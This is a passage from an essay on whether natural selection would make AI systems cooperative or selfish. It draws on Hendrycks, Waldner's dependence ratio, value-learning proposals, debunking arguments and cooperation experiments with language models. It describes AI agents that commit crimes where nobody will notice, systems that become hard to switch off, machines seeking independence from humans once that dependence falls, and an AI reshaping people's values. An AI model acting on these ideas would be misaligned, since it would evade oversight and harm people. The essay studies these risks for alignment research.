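His case for machines relies largely on analogy. He argues that AI based on neural networks can in principle use any solution that evolution has found, and that since cooperation helped living things, it should help machines too. He adds that a machine's solution could be "more discerning and complex" than a biological one. This makes his argument less reassuring, because a discerning machine might work out exactly whom it can safely exploit, as Danielson's reciprocal cooperator did.

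Vallstrom uses the argument to explain the Fermi paradox, which is that intelligent life seems likely to have arisen elsewhere but nobody has found any sign of it. If advanced machines gain little from extra resources, they have no reason to fill the galaxy. But the sky would also look empty if no such machines existed, so its emptiness is weak evidence about how they behave.

### Why Hendrycks expects selfish machines

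Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, also expects evolution to act on machines, but he thinks it will make them selfish. He takes three conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin:

1. Individuals vary in their traits.
2. Later versions resemble earlier ones.
3. Some variants spread faster than others.

Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet all three conditions for natural selection. Developers adapt them to different tasks, build new ones from existing code and data, and copy the successful ones, so selection can occur without genes or parents.

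By a selfish trait he means one that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. Lions that kill the cubs of rival males leave more offspring, so a gene for kindness to all cubs would soon disappear. He imagines one company telling its AI agent never to break the law and another telling its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and it can also commit crimes when they are profitable and nobody will notice. It will tend to earn more, so competitors will copy it. A system that people can easily switch off is also less likely to survive than one on which a business has come to depend.

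Less scrupulous agents need only a small reproductive advantage to become common. If they start as 1 per cent of the population and multiply 5 per cent faster than the rest each generation, they make up half of it after about 94 generations. Hendrycks thinks many generations of AI could eventually pass within minutes.

In his essay *The Selfish Machine*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry (2025) replies that Lewontin's conditions do not determine which traits spread. Dogs meet all three conditions, and breeders have made most of them gentle. In his view, selection tends to produce selfishness only when it is blind, and AI systems were still domesticated because humans decided which ones to build and release. He argues that companies want products that customers trust, and points out that flying has become much safer even though airlines compete fiercely. The essay is based on a paper of the same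 name that he wrote with Simon Friederich. The paper leaves aside the separate argument that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to preserve itself.

Breeders, however, can select only for what they notice. Boudry himself quotes Darwin's remark that man can act "only on external and visible characters". A company that rewards profit will unintentionally select for profitable crimes that it doesn't detect in its agent. The comparison with airlines is also limited because passengers choose airlines for their own safety, while the victims of an AI agent's crimes may not be its customers.

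Boudry agrees with Hendrycks that superintelligent machines might well evolve a desire for dominance if people let them compete in a truly Darwinian environment. He and Hendrycks therefore disagree mainly about how long humans will control which machines get copied. Hendrycks expects competition to make companies and governments hand over that control.

### Where Vallstrom and Hendrycks disagree

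Vallstrom and Hendrycks both accept that cooperation can evolve under some conditions. They disagree about the factual question of whether machines will meet those conditions.

Part of the question is whether a machine gains less and less from extra resources. Vallstrom's evidence mostly concerns human well-being, such as the finding that life satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income. But selection depends on how well a system spreads, not on how satisfied it is. If a second data centre lets a program run twice as many copies of itself, its returns have not diminished. Vallstrom answers that nothing can multiply exponentially for long, because every copy takes up space, and that animals generally do not reproduce as fast as they could. That is true, but when space is limited, the systems that fill it first leave less for the others.

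Machines may also have little to gain from cooperating with humans. Vallstrom's foragers are roughly equal in ability and will sometimes need one another. Hendrycks argues that selfish humans depend heavily on other people, while AIs may eventually depend on nobody. He grants that AIs might at first want humans in a group because varied groups make better decisions. But in his view, once AIs were better at everything, adding humans would no longer improve those decisions.

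Vallstrom could be right about how machines treat one another while Hendrycks is right about how they treat people. That would produce the split between machines and humans that Hutchins feared. Hendrycks himself expects AIs to form groups that cooperate far better than human groups do.

### Waldner's period of cooperation

Waldner (2025), in *Open Opportunities in AI Safety, Alignment, and Ethics (AI SAE)*, expects that machines will at first have reason to cooperate with humans, though perhaps only for a time. An advanced AI will probably begin as software on servers and will need people to act for it in the physical world. Using existing human institutions will also be easier than building replacements. Waldner warns that this early cooperation could be exploitative, since a machine can use people without respecting their interests.

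Waldner defines a dependence ratio to describe how the period might end. It is the fraction of critical resources that must still pass through human infrastructure, where the resources include energy, computing power, manufacturing, transport and security. The ratio starts near 1 and falls as machines build their own supply chains. Independence becomes a real option when the ratio is close to zero and machines would gain sufficiently more from independence than from cooperation. The process can reinforce itself, because less dependence frees resources for machines to become more capable, which further increases the gain from independence.

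The ratio may not capture what matters most, because a machine that generates all its own power but cannot make computer chips still needs whoever makes them, even if chips are a small fraction of what it uses. People might extend the period considerably by keeping control of one thing that machines cannot operate without.

Waldner proposes that institutions offset the difference in payoffs. Suppose cooperative systems earn 50 and independent ones earn 70. A tax of 15 on independence and a subsidy of 10 for cooperation would give cooperative systems 60 and independent ones 55, so cooperation would spread. If independent systems could later earn 120, the tax and subsidy together would have to exceed 70. Waldner therefore also wants humans to enhance their own abilities, so that the gap grows more slowly. Waldner admits that governments and companies often fail to enforce such measures when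 they would gain by abandoning them.

Waldner's wider programme is to build moral distinctions into the internal representations of AI systems. Researchers would look for features that correspond to concepts such as fairness or harm, and alter them to see whether behaviour changes as predicted. Waldner recognises that a system could represent these distinctions without acting on them.

Waldner also suggests that shared values partly signal group membership, so a machine whose values included all of humanity in its group might keep cooperating after it stopped needing people. But machines without such values might do better, which is also the weakness of the built-in empathy in Hutchins's proposal. The values would last only if institutions kept offsetting this disadvantage, and by then the institutions might have to restrain machines that no longer depended on them.

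### Trade between people with different values

Forethought examines trade as another way parties with different goals might all do well. In its example, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob about litter, so Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both think the world has improved. On a larger scale, one group might want a pleasant life for everyone in the Milky Way, while another wants as much happiness as possible anywhere. The first group could have the Milky Way and the second all the other galaxies within reach.

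This works because the first group needs only one galaxy. If both groups want as many galaxies as possible for different purposes, neither has much to offer the other. They can still gain if one use of a galaxy serves both purposes, as when people who value bliss and people who value wisdom create a society that is both blissful and wise. But Forethought thinks such a compromise is unlikely to achieve much when each group's ideal is very specific. Similar values can even make trade harder. Two people who care only about worshipping their own, different gods may have less to exchange than either has with an environmentalist. The agents with the least to gain from trade are thus often the ones that would fight at even odds.

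Bargaining also makes threats possible. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, she can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he pays her. Whether or not he pays, Bob is then worse off than if Alice had never existed. Forethought thinks that even a small share of resources used to carry out such threats could destroy most of the future's value, if bad things outweigh good ones. It also warns that if a few people hold all the power, there may be no one to bargain for the right values.

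### Whom selection would protect

Selection would favour machines that cooperate with whoever makes cooperation worthwhile, starting with copies of the same program, which are in effect close kin. Those partners would include humans while machines depended on them.

It might never include others, like those left out of Gauthier's agreement. Forethought gives the example of digital minds, which developers could design to serve without complaint, or even to enjoy serving. Someone who cared about these beings could pay others to treat them well, but their safety would then depend on that person's wealth.

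Even cooperation that included everyone would not be good simply because selection favoured it. Hendrycks criticises technologists who welcome machines replacing humans, such as the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who has said that it is okay if humans do not remain "the crown of creation". Hendrycks thinks many of them confuse evolution with progress, and points out that evolution has also given humans xenophobia and a harmful appetite for sugar. This objection, if sound, applies equally whether selection favours selfish machines or cooperative ones.

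This objection applies directly to Vallstrom's paper, because he draws moral suggestions from what advanced civilisations apparently do not do. Since none seems to have colonised a whole galaxy, he suggests that humans probably shouldn't either. Since none has come to Earth to relieve suffering, he concludes that utilitarianism, the view that people should produce as much well-being as possible, is seemingly mistaken. Both inferences need the premise, which he states, that these civilisations have evolved morally as well as technologically. But on his account, evolving morally means getting better at solving problems of cooperation, and he says that contacting humans would bring such a civilisation almost no benefit. If these civilisations exist, their absence from Earth may show only how skilled cooperators treat beings that have almost nothing to offer them.

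## Evolved human values as the target for AI

Vallstrom drew moral lessons from what selection might have produced on other planets. A more modest proposal is to build AI to serve human values and use evolutionary psychology, the study of how natural selection shaped the human mind, to find out what those values are. This proposal relies on the third bridging premise, that humans want machines to follow the norm. It does not assume that evolved norms are true or that a machine would have its own reasons to follow them.

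Roger Dearnaley's LessWrong post *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* proposes using evolution to define the values an AI should learn. Value learning means having an AI find out what people value, so that programmers don't have to write it all down. Dearnaley assumes that engineers have already built AIs that have this goal and that these AIs need a definition of "human values". He would define human values as the evolved adaptations that make people prefer some outcomes to others.

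### What the AI is to learn

Evolved human preferences include flowers, parks, mild weather, honesty and a fair amount of freedom. The AI has to learn both the preferences that serve a person's own interests and family and the compromises that let people live together. For example, a person may want all the money in the town's banks but accept that most of it belongs to others and that taking it will bring punishment.

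Dearnaley thinks the moral intuitions people share through evolution rank some outcomes and leave others unranked, which mathematicians call a partial ordering. Suppose a town's AI could bring about a new park, a new library, a new concert hall or a poisoned water supply. There are 24 ways to rank these from best to worst. If everyone's intuitions agree only that poisoned water is the worst, six of the 24 rankings fit them. An AI with any of these six rankings would count as aligned, meaning that its goals are compatible with those of the people it serves, but one that preferred poisoned water to a library would not.

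This makes the target easier to hit, but somebody still has to choose between the park and the library. Dearnaley sees the remaining freedom as room for good design. He notes that societies balance individual rights against group cohesion in different ways, and he expects a flexible species to adapt its rules to its circumstances.

Dearnaley also writes that he is "definitely not making or endorsing any sort of moral-realist claims". Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks of them. When Dearnaley says that people should do something, he means that humans tend to judge that they should, that doing it would help them survive and reproduce, or that an engineer's customers would be happier. In an earlier series of posts, *AI, Alignment, and Ethics*, he claimed that evolution solves the problem of getting an "ought" from an "is". He now says that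 evolutionary moral psychology "ducks" it, which is more accurate, because describing what people want does not establish that designers should provide it. For the easiest cases, he can add a premise that nearly everyone accepts, that they don't want AI to kill everybody, but he has no such premise for questions that divide people.

Dearnaley concedes that evolutionary psychology is immature and that much of it is plausible stories that are hard to test. He offers it as a definition of the target and a place to start, and expects AIs to do most of the remaining research. AIs could also learn a good deal about human values without evolutionary psychology. Human values have a rational structure, as de Font-Reaulx (2025) argues in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, so an AI can infer a person's values from their other values as well as from their behaviour. If it knows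 that a woman wants to see her grandchildren grow up, it can guess that she would value a treatment she has never heard of, without knowing how the love of grandchildren evolved.

### How evolution is meant to settle hard cases

Anyone building an AI to serve human values has to decide whose values count. Dearnaley compares AI to a beaver's dam, which evolution shaped for the benefit of the family that built it. But humans live in groups much larger than families, and they evolved a sense of fairness under which every member of the group counts. Since trade now connects billions of people, he concludes that an AI should care about all humans equally, and to some extent about their dogs and cats. The conclusion is attractive, but the argument for it depends on people belonging to one trading society, so it would leave out an isolated people that traded with nobody.

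Dearnaley gives the AI itself no moral weight. Every intelligent being our ancestors met had evolved, so it had its own interests, which they had to fight or accommodate. Engineers, however, can try to build an AI that cares only about human welfare, which he compares to the talking cow in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* that wants to be eaten. He would give moral weight to a human mind copied into a computer, because its motives evolved. He had already defended a privileged role for evolved beings in *2.5. Evolution and Ethics*. He warns that granting rights to a very capable machine that isn't fully aligned could lead to human extinction.

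This fits badly with his definition of human values. Many people feel that suffering matters whoever is suffering, and Dearnaley admits that his view seems exploitative. He appeals to what would be adaptive to overrule that feeling, but what is adaptive is not the same as what people value. One reader objected that a sentient being's suffering matters "full stop", and suggested storing such a machine, switched off, until people could look after it safely. Dearnaley had no problem with this. The danger he describes comes from giving the machine power, and people can care whether it suffers without giving it power.

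Evolution has also left people with tastes that no longer suit them. A love of sugar and fat helped hunter-gatherers but can now lead to diabetes. Dearnaley considers whether an AI should respect the tastes people have, the tastes they would have if they had evolved for their present environment, or something in between. He says evolutionary psychology doesn't answer this, though it may explain why societies leave people alone when little is at stake and use warnings and social pressure when the stakes are higher. For serious cases, he falls back on the older proposal he had set out to replace.

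### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought better. It introduces the idea with a man called Fred, who has to choose between two boxes. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and wants to help Fred will not simply hand him box A. Fred's volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is what he would choose if he knew the facts.

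To extrapolate everyone's volition, the AI would correct factual mistakes like Fred's and work out which plans people would prefer if they were cleverer or had longer to think. It would also consider what kind of people they wish they were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve. He says that Steve hurts people, but his real motive is hatred, and he believes that hatred never justifies killing. The AI would leave the killing out of Fred's volition, because a less hateful Fred would be horrified by it. Yudkowsky distinguishes "human", which is what we are, from "humane", which is what we wish we were. The AI would also predict how people would influence one another as they matured, since nobody grows up in isolation.

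The AI would act only where these extrapolated wishes agree strongly enough. Strength and clarity would count as well as numbers, so a strong, clear wish held by 10 per cent of people might block a weak and confused one held by 60 per cent. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if our distant future selves would probably prize cheesecake for reasons that nobody today could understand, Yudkowsky thinks the AI should not fill people's lives with cheesecake, but should probably stop them from destroying the cheesecake that exists. If people's wishes proved too chaotic to predict, the AI would suspend itself or call a programmer.

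Dearnaley doubts that the extrapolation would converge, or that it would converge on only one result. The passage he quotes from LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* describes only predicting people's idealised wishes and finding which converge. Yudkowsky's precautions partly answer the doubt, since his AI does little where wishes diverge, but this means it will do very little if they diverge on most things.

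Yudkowsky starts from what people would want on reflection, regardless of where those wants came from, whereas Dearnaley starts from what natural selection made people want and extrapolates when an evolved value serves them badly. One reader said Dearnaley's approach was more a continuation of Yudkowsky's idea than an alternative to it, and Dearnaley accepted that his title had oversimplified.

He adds his own condition, that the AI should ask what people would want if they were also "more evolved", up to a point. Spencer would have recognised the difficulty with this. People better adapted to a rich country with contraception might want as many children as they could raise and little else. They might also be better at cheating without getting caught. Someone who wishes they liked sugar less is not wishing for either change.

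### Values that conflict, and values that are dangerous to copy

Another reader objected that human values conflict, so they can't be the same as what is good or right. Dearnaley replied that his definition covers only the values that the great majority share. These could include conditional values, so if people who grew up in a society under threat reliably cared more about group cohesion, the AI would learn that too. The reader answered that people seem more evenly split in politics, at least over values they can't satisfy separately. Neighbours can each paint their house the colour they like, but a country has to have one immigration policy. Dearnaley's proposal is weakest here, because a powerful AI would affect many such policies and his definition gives no basis for choosing between them.

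The reader also said that copying human values would not make an AI safe, because they include ambition and a drive to dominate others. Dearnaley agreed that an AI with human drives would be dangerous. In his view, an AI should learn that people want to stay alive without acquiring a wish to stay alive for its own sake, much as a vet can satisfy a dog's appetite for bones without sharing it. But an AI with no ambition of its own might still faithfully serve somebody who wants to dominate everyone else. Dearnaley would prevent this by having the AI count everyone equally. That uses one evolved value, fairness, to restrain another, and the fact that both evolved doesn't determine which should take priority.

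Human values also change. In *AI, Alignment, and Ethics*, Dearnaley warned that genetic engineering could alter them dramatically and that AI would inevitably influence the process. An AI tasked with satisfying people could then simplify its task by changing their values to ones that are easier to satisfy.

### Street's Darwinian dilemma

So far the difficulty has been to find out what people value. Debunking arguments raise the possibility that an AI could learn this perfectly and still have the wrong values. A well-known version is by Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*. She argues against realists, who believe that some truths about what is good, or about what people have reason to do, hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes. Her argument runs as follows:

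1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value.
2. If realism is true, either this influence had nothing to do with the independent truths about value, or selection favoured ancestors who could grasp those truths.
3. If it had nothing to do with them, most of our value judgements are probably wrong, since only a coincidence would have made them true.
4. The claim that selection favoured ancestors who grasped the truths is a scientific hypothesis, and a poor one.
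5. Therefore realists cannot satisfactorily explain how our values are related to the truth.

Step 4 is plausible because biologists don't seem to need moral truths in their explanations. Parents who cared for their children left more descendants, whether or not it is good to care for children.

As evidence for step 1, Street lists judgements that people make in many times and cultures, such as that we owe more to our own children than to strangers, and that we have reason to repay kindness. She argues that creatures with opposite judgements, such as that kinship is a reason to harm someone, would have attacked their own offspring and died out. In her account, selection worked on simpler tendencies, like the pull a bird feels towards feeding its chicks, rather than giving people these judgements ready-made. Humans later became able to put these tendencies into words and question them.

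Street admits that her evolutionary claims are speculative and that her conclusions hold only if those claims are roughly right. Other philosophers have challenged both halves of the dilemma. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends the possibility that moral attitudes track moral facts, arguing that the three main objections to it are flawed. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that which half of the dilemma realists can accept depends on whether a certain normative claim is true, such as the claim that pain is bad. If it is true, selection led us to a true belief by making us avoid pain. If it is false, selection misled us, and realists should accept that we are badly wrong about value. On this view, evolution raises no new problem for realists, although they still have to decide whether pain is bad.

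Street's argument may also prove too much. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) discusses the common response that if the argument defeats realism about reasons for action, it also defeats realism about reasons for belief. What counts as good evidence, including good evidence for evolution, would then depend on our attitudes.

Street solves the dilemma by giving up realism. She describes a view on which your reasons depend on the judgements you would hold in reflective equilibrium, after adjusting them until they fitted together. On this view, evolution could not have led us away from the truth about value as a whole, because that truth depends on attitudes that evolution helped form. A realist who accepts the dilemma has to doubt nearly all of our values, while someone who gives up realism can keep most of them, so no one can tell from the dilemma alone which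 values to correct.

### Why debunking matters for AI

Dale and Saad (2024) argue in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* that solving the alignment problem requires addressing debunking arguments on a wide range of technical, normative and metaethical approaches. (Metaethics is the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true.) They think hardly anyone working on alignment can ignore these arguments, so Dearnaley probably can't either, even though he isn't a realist.

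They explain debunking with an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. In it, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have good grounds for it. If evolution gave us all our values in the same way, and we can't correct its effects, then designers have no idea what an AI should value. Telling the AI to follow the true moral theory would not help, because the judgement that it should do so is one of the values in doubt.

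Dale and Saad consider sweeping arguments against evolved values the least plausible. Arguments against particular values, such as retribution or favouring our own species, are harder to dismiss, and they leave us other values we can use to make corrections.

Giving up moral realism does not fully protect moral beliefs from objections based on how they evolved. Suppose that what is right is whatever people would settle on after fully informed reflection. If people would stop believing that it is always wrong to waste food once they knew how that belief had evolved, then on this view the facts about its evolution count against it.

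Debunking could also affect each of the main things that designers might aim at.

| Target for the AI | Example | How debunking could change it |
|---|---|---|
| People's psychology | What people prefer | They might prefer to give up a value after learning how it evolved |
| The result of a procedure | A vote | It might change who gets a vote, or which procedure seems fair |
| A stated moral standard | Benefit all sentient beings | It might weaken the case for that standard or strengthen a rival |
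| A standard the AI must work out | Whatever the true moral theory requires | The AI would have to assess debunking arguments itself |

Their case is weakest for the target in the top row, which includes Dearnaley's proposal. People like sugar regardless of how they came to like it, so an AI that serves their present preferences can ignore how those preferences arose. The origin matters only if people would revise their preferences because of it. But Dearnaley wants the AI to respect such revisions when an evolved value harms people, so their case applies to his proposal too.

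Dale and Saad also predict practical problems. An AI that never met debunking arguments in training might read one later and change its values. Designers could try to remove the arguments from its training data, but their premises are scattered throughout writing about evolution and knowledge. The AI might also notice the gap and infer that the missing arguments were good ones. Teaching it how to respond is difficult because experts disagree about the right responses, so designers have no agreed examples to use. An AI that had learned to respond to such arguments might also seek out the ones that would rid it of values it found hard to satisfy.

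They don't support these predictions with experiments. The predictions apply mainly to an AI that holds its values because it thinks they are correct, since a machine that simply has the goal of making paperclips has no moral belief to debunk.

Dale and Saad would rather have an AI change its values too little than too much, because a mistaken change could make a safe AI catastrophic, while a correct response to debunking would not be enough to make a dangerous AI safe. They suggest giving power to a parliament of AIs with different outlooks, which could act only when most or all of its members agreed. Their example uses three copies of the language model GPT-4, playing a utilitarian, a believer in strict moral duties and a defender of common sense. Researchers would give them invented evidence that the belief that early death is bad evolved without any connection to moral truth. The three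 would then vote on whether to kill someone in return for a slightly larger budget, and a single vote against would prevent the killing. However, copies of one model may share mistakes that playing different roles doesn't remove. Dale and Saad concede that the approach works badly in situations like motorway driving, where doing nothing can be as dangerous as acting.

### Favouring one's own group

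Selection plausibly explains why people care more about their own group than about outsiders. Suppose a government's AI has 1,000 doses of a vaccine, which would save 10 lives at home or 50 abroad. If the AI gives an outsider's life a weight of *v* relative to a citizen's, it will send the doses abroad when 50*v* > 10, or *v* > 0.2. The table adds two other situations. In one, an outbreak at home raises the number of citizens the doses would save to 40. In the other, the AI could seize another country's doses, which would save 10 citizens but cause 50 outsiders to die.

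| Weight on an outsider's life | 10 at home or 50 abroad | 40 at home or 50 abroad | Seize the doses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (keep the partiality) | Home | Home | Yes |
| 0.5 (weaken it) | Abroad | Home | No |
| 1 (drop it) | Abroad | Abroad | No |

Even an AI that valued citizens and outsiders equally would seize the outsiders' doses if doing so saved 60 citizens and led to the deaths of 50 outsiders. People who object to that need a separate rule against taking what belongs to others, however much weight they give to outsiders' lives.

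One could make a debunking argument against the low weight. Selection favoured partiality because groups whose members supported one another did better, and it would have favoured partiality whether or not outsiders mattered less. The feeling that they matter less is therefore poor evidence that they do. This removes a reason for setting *v* at 0.1 without giving one for setting it at 1.

The same argument seems to apply to parents' love for their children. Dale and Saad worry that an AI trained to reject prejudice against other species as a relic of tribalism might then reject warranted beliefs about the importance of friends and family. But parental partiality has other support, because children do better when particular adults are responsible for them, and anyone who cares about all children equally can see the advantage of that arrangement. This supports letting parents feed their own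 children first, but not counting a foreign child's life as a tenth of a citizen's.

Dearnaley would drop partiality between human groups. When a reader warned that evolved values lead to tribalism, he answered that people should treat the whole species as their tribe in a world of eight billion people and nuclear-armed alliances. He added that the instinct to think in small groups had been maladaptive for millennia. The reader replied that technologically advanced tribes were currently destroying one another. Evolutionary fitness is also an unreliable reason to be impartial, because a country's people might leave more descendants by taking the land of a neighbour too weak to strike back.

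How far an AI should favour some people over others should depend on what it controls. Dale and Saad suggest that a personal assistant that affects only its owner may follow the owner's preferences, while a system that can shape humanity's future should not depend on any one person's. An assistant may buy a birthday present for its owner's daughter without buying one for every other child. An AI that allocates vaccines between two countries decides who survives in both, so it should give outsiders much more weight than our evolved feelings do, and perhaps equal weight. That moral judgement needs a standard that evolution doesn't supply.

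### Where a standard could come from

People might correct their values by reflecting on them. Many who think hard about distant strangers come to care more about them, but others decide they want to be more loyal to their own country. If the two groups were equally firm, Yudkowsky's AI would have no agreement to act on. Using reflection as the standard assumes that considered attitudes have more authority than unconsidered ones, and that people would reach much the same view whichever arguments they heard first. It also assumes that evolution hasn't distorted all of people's values, since they can only test some of those values against others.

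Consistency is a more limited standard. A citizen may expect other countries to send vaccine when his own runs short, yet refuse to send any when they run short. He could become consistent by agreeing to send vaccine or by no longer expecting it, and he needs some other value to choose between the two. Consistency also wouldn't require Petersen's coherent Caligula to change, because his values are already consistent.

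The two countries might instead agree on a rule, for example that each first protects its health workers and then sends the remaining doses wherever they save the most lives. Like the agreements Gauthier and Hutchins imagined, this assumes that somebody has already decided who takes part and that neither side can dictate terms. Debunking might help to widen the group. Dale and Saad think that excluding digital minds might lose its justification if people exclude them only because their ancestors never had a chance to cooperate with any. There would still need to be a positive reason to include them.

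An independent moral truth would fix the weight regardless of what people felt or agreed. Relying on one assumes that it exists and that people, or an AI, can recognise it despite their evolved feelings, and Street's dilemma calls this into question. Dale and Saad cite the philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who argue that evolution undermines egoism but not impartial concern for everyone. If they are right, *v* should be 1. But a value isn't true just because selection fails to explain it, since selection doesn't directly explain a passion for collecting stamps either.

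Because people disagree about all four standards, Dale and Saad's advice to change values slowly is reasonable, but it isn't neutral. If the vaccine AI keeps its low weight on outsiders until its overseers are sure, they can still correct the weight later, but people abroad will have died in the meantime for lack of the vaccine.

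## Experiments on cooperation among artificial agents

Several of the writers discussed so far predict what artificial agents would do if people left them to deal with one another, and Hutchins proposed a simulation to find out. Researchers have run simpler experiments of this kind for more than forty years. Many recent ones use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

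Agents in these experiments may cooperate for different reasons. Under selection, agents that do well multiply and the others disappear. Under learning, an agent changes its own behaviour in response to its results. A language model may also cooperate because it imitates the human writing it was trained on, which often includes advice to do one's fair share, and because its developers then trained it to give responses that people approve of. Selection and learning can show that cooperation benefited the agents in the experiment, but imitation shows only that the model already tended to cooperate before the experiment began.

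### Early tournaments and models

In 1980 Robert Axelrod published the results of a tournament in which game theorists had submitted programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Unlike Danielson's players, these programs could not read one another's code. The winner was Tit for Tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the other player did last. It also won a second, larger tournament, although the entrants knew how it had won the first. Axelrod then simulated selection among these human-written programs, with each multiplying in proportion to its score. One program that exploited trusting opponents spread at first but declined once its victims had died out. Programs that cooperated but retaliated became more common.

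The computer scientist Luís Moniz Pereira later recommended evolutionary simulations as a way to rethink the design of moral machines. In *Machine Ethics*, he argues that as early humans came to depend more on cooperation, they had to compete for good partners, and that shared morals helped attract them. Following Boehm, he adds that the most damaging free riders were bullies who took what they wanted, and that mathematical models of altruism had left them out. Most of the experiments below also leave out bullies, because every agent has the same power.

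### Cooperation whatever the stakes

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested whether current language models cooperate because they gain from it. In their game, six players start with 40 units each and can put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, a catastrophe destroys all their savings with probability *p*.

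An equal split of the target costs each player 20 and leaves each with 20. If nobody pays, each player can expect 40(1 − *p*), so paying is better for the group only when *p* is above one half. At a 90 per cent risk, paying leaves each player with 20 instead of an expected 4. At a 10 per cent risk, it leaves each with 20 instead of an expected 36, and at zero risk any payment is a loss.

The table shows how much each model paid on average when six copies of it played together. For the last three columns, the instructions also said that "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff".

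| | Usual instructions, no risk | Own payoff only, no risk | Own payoff only, 10% risk | Own payoff only, 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| **Grok 4.20** | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |
| **Best for the group** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

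Under the usual instructions, four of the five models paid heavily to prevent a catastrophe that could not happen. A very cautious player might sensibly pay 20 to remove a 10 per cent risk of losing everything, but caution does not explain paying when there is no risk. Concern for the other players does not explain it either, since the payments did them no good. In an earlier version of the game played by humans, by contrast, half of the groups reached the target when the risk was 90 per cent, and none did when it was 10 per cent.

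Three of the models could usually identify which choice had the higher average payoff at a given risk, but they kept contributing about the same amount. They also responded to their partners only in simple ways. With five scripted partners who never contributed, Qwen put in another 12 units on average after the target had become impossible to reach. Grok kept contributing to pools that were already full. When Grok played with other models, most of them contributed less than usual and so gained from Grok's contributions.

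None of this involved selection, and there was little learning. Imitation of human text is a plausible explanation, since people often recommend an equal split, but Huynh and colleagues offer such explanations only as hypotheses. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), language models as a group cooperated more as the payoffs grew, while a simulated population under selection moved towards constant defection. The comparison is only descriptive, because the models were fixed and the simulated strategies could spread, but it shows that we cannot infer the effects of selection from how a trained model behaves.

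Designers also cannot count on more careful reasoning or longer memory to produce better cooperation. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) tested models in public goods games, where players pay into a common fund. They found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, became free riders. *SODE* (2026), a framework for testing agents in repeated games, reports that models trained mainly to follow instructions can stay cooperative when others exploit them, while reasoning models may give up cooperation for a short-term gain. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), a longer memory of past play reduced cooperation, even though the experimenters told the agents that another round was very likely, which in theory favours cooperation.

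### Selecting the models that do best

If people keep the agents that earn most, which ones they keep depends partly on which other agents they compare them with. Qwen often paid 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth. Suppose it does this in a group with five Gemini players who pay 20 each. The pool reaches 118 and misses the target by 2. At a 90 per cent risk, each Gemini player can now expect 2 units and Qwen can expect 2.2. If Qwen had paid 2 in the last round, everyone would have kept 20. Qwen does far worse than it could have, but still better than its partners, so a comparison within the group would favour it.

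Huynh and colleagues used the payoffs they had measured to simulate populations in which agents tend to copy higher earners. When the population was a single group of six, selection favoured Qwen. At a 90 per cent risk, groups reached the target in 47 per cent of games, compared with 76 per cent when the model was chosen at random. In a population of 30 agents who met at random, imitators could also compare Qwen players with Gemini players in successful groups, and selection favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk. The switch from Qwen to Gemini occurred with a population of only seven or eight.

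The size of the groups in which agents interact also affects cooperation. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 people who each use an AI assistant. They asked versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT to write strategies with either a collective or a selfish attitude and to turn them into code. The simulated users then tended to copy the model and attitude of others who had earned more. The results after 2,000 generations are below, with welfare on a scale from 0, the lowest total payoff the game allows, to 100, the highest.

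| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying for a public good | 40% | 11% | 65 | 4 |
| Preventing a shared disaster | 18% | 9% | 57 | 23 |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91 | 15 |

Large groups do so badly in the public goods game partly because each contributor gets less back. The game doubles every unit a player contributes and divides it equally among the group, so a contributor gets back half a unit in a group of four but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. Small groups also vary more in their makeup. If 40 per cent of users are collective, a collective user's three partners will all be collective about 6 per cent of the time, but 63 partners almost never will be. The few fully cooperative groups do very well, and others copy their members.

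The selection here acts on strategies that language models wrote, and so partly on what those models had absorbed from human text. Selfish users gained at the expense of collective ones in the same group, and once selfish users had taken over, nearly everyone was worse off. Real users might behave differently, because they stay with familiar products and don't always know how much their neighbours' assistants earn.

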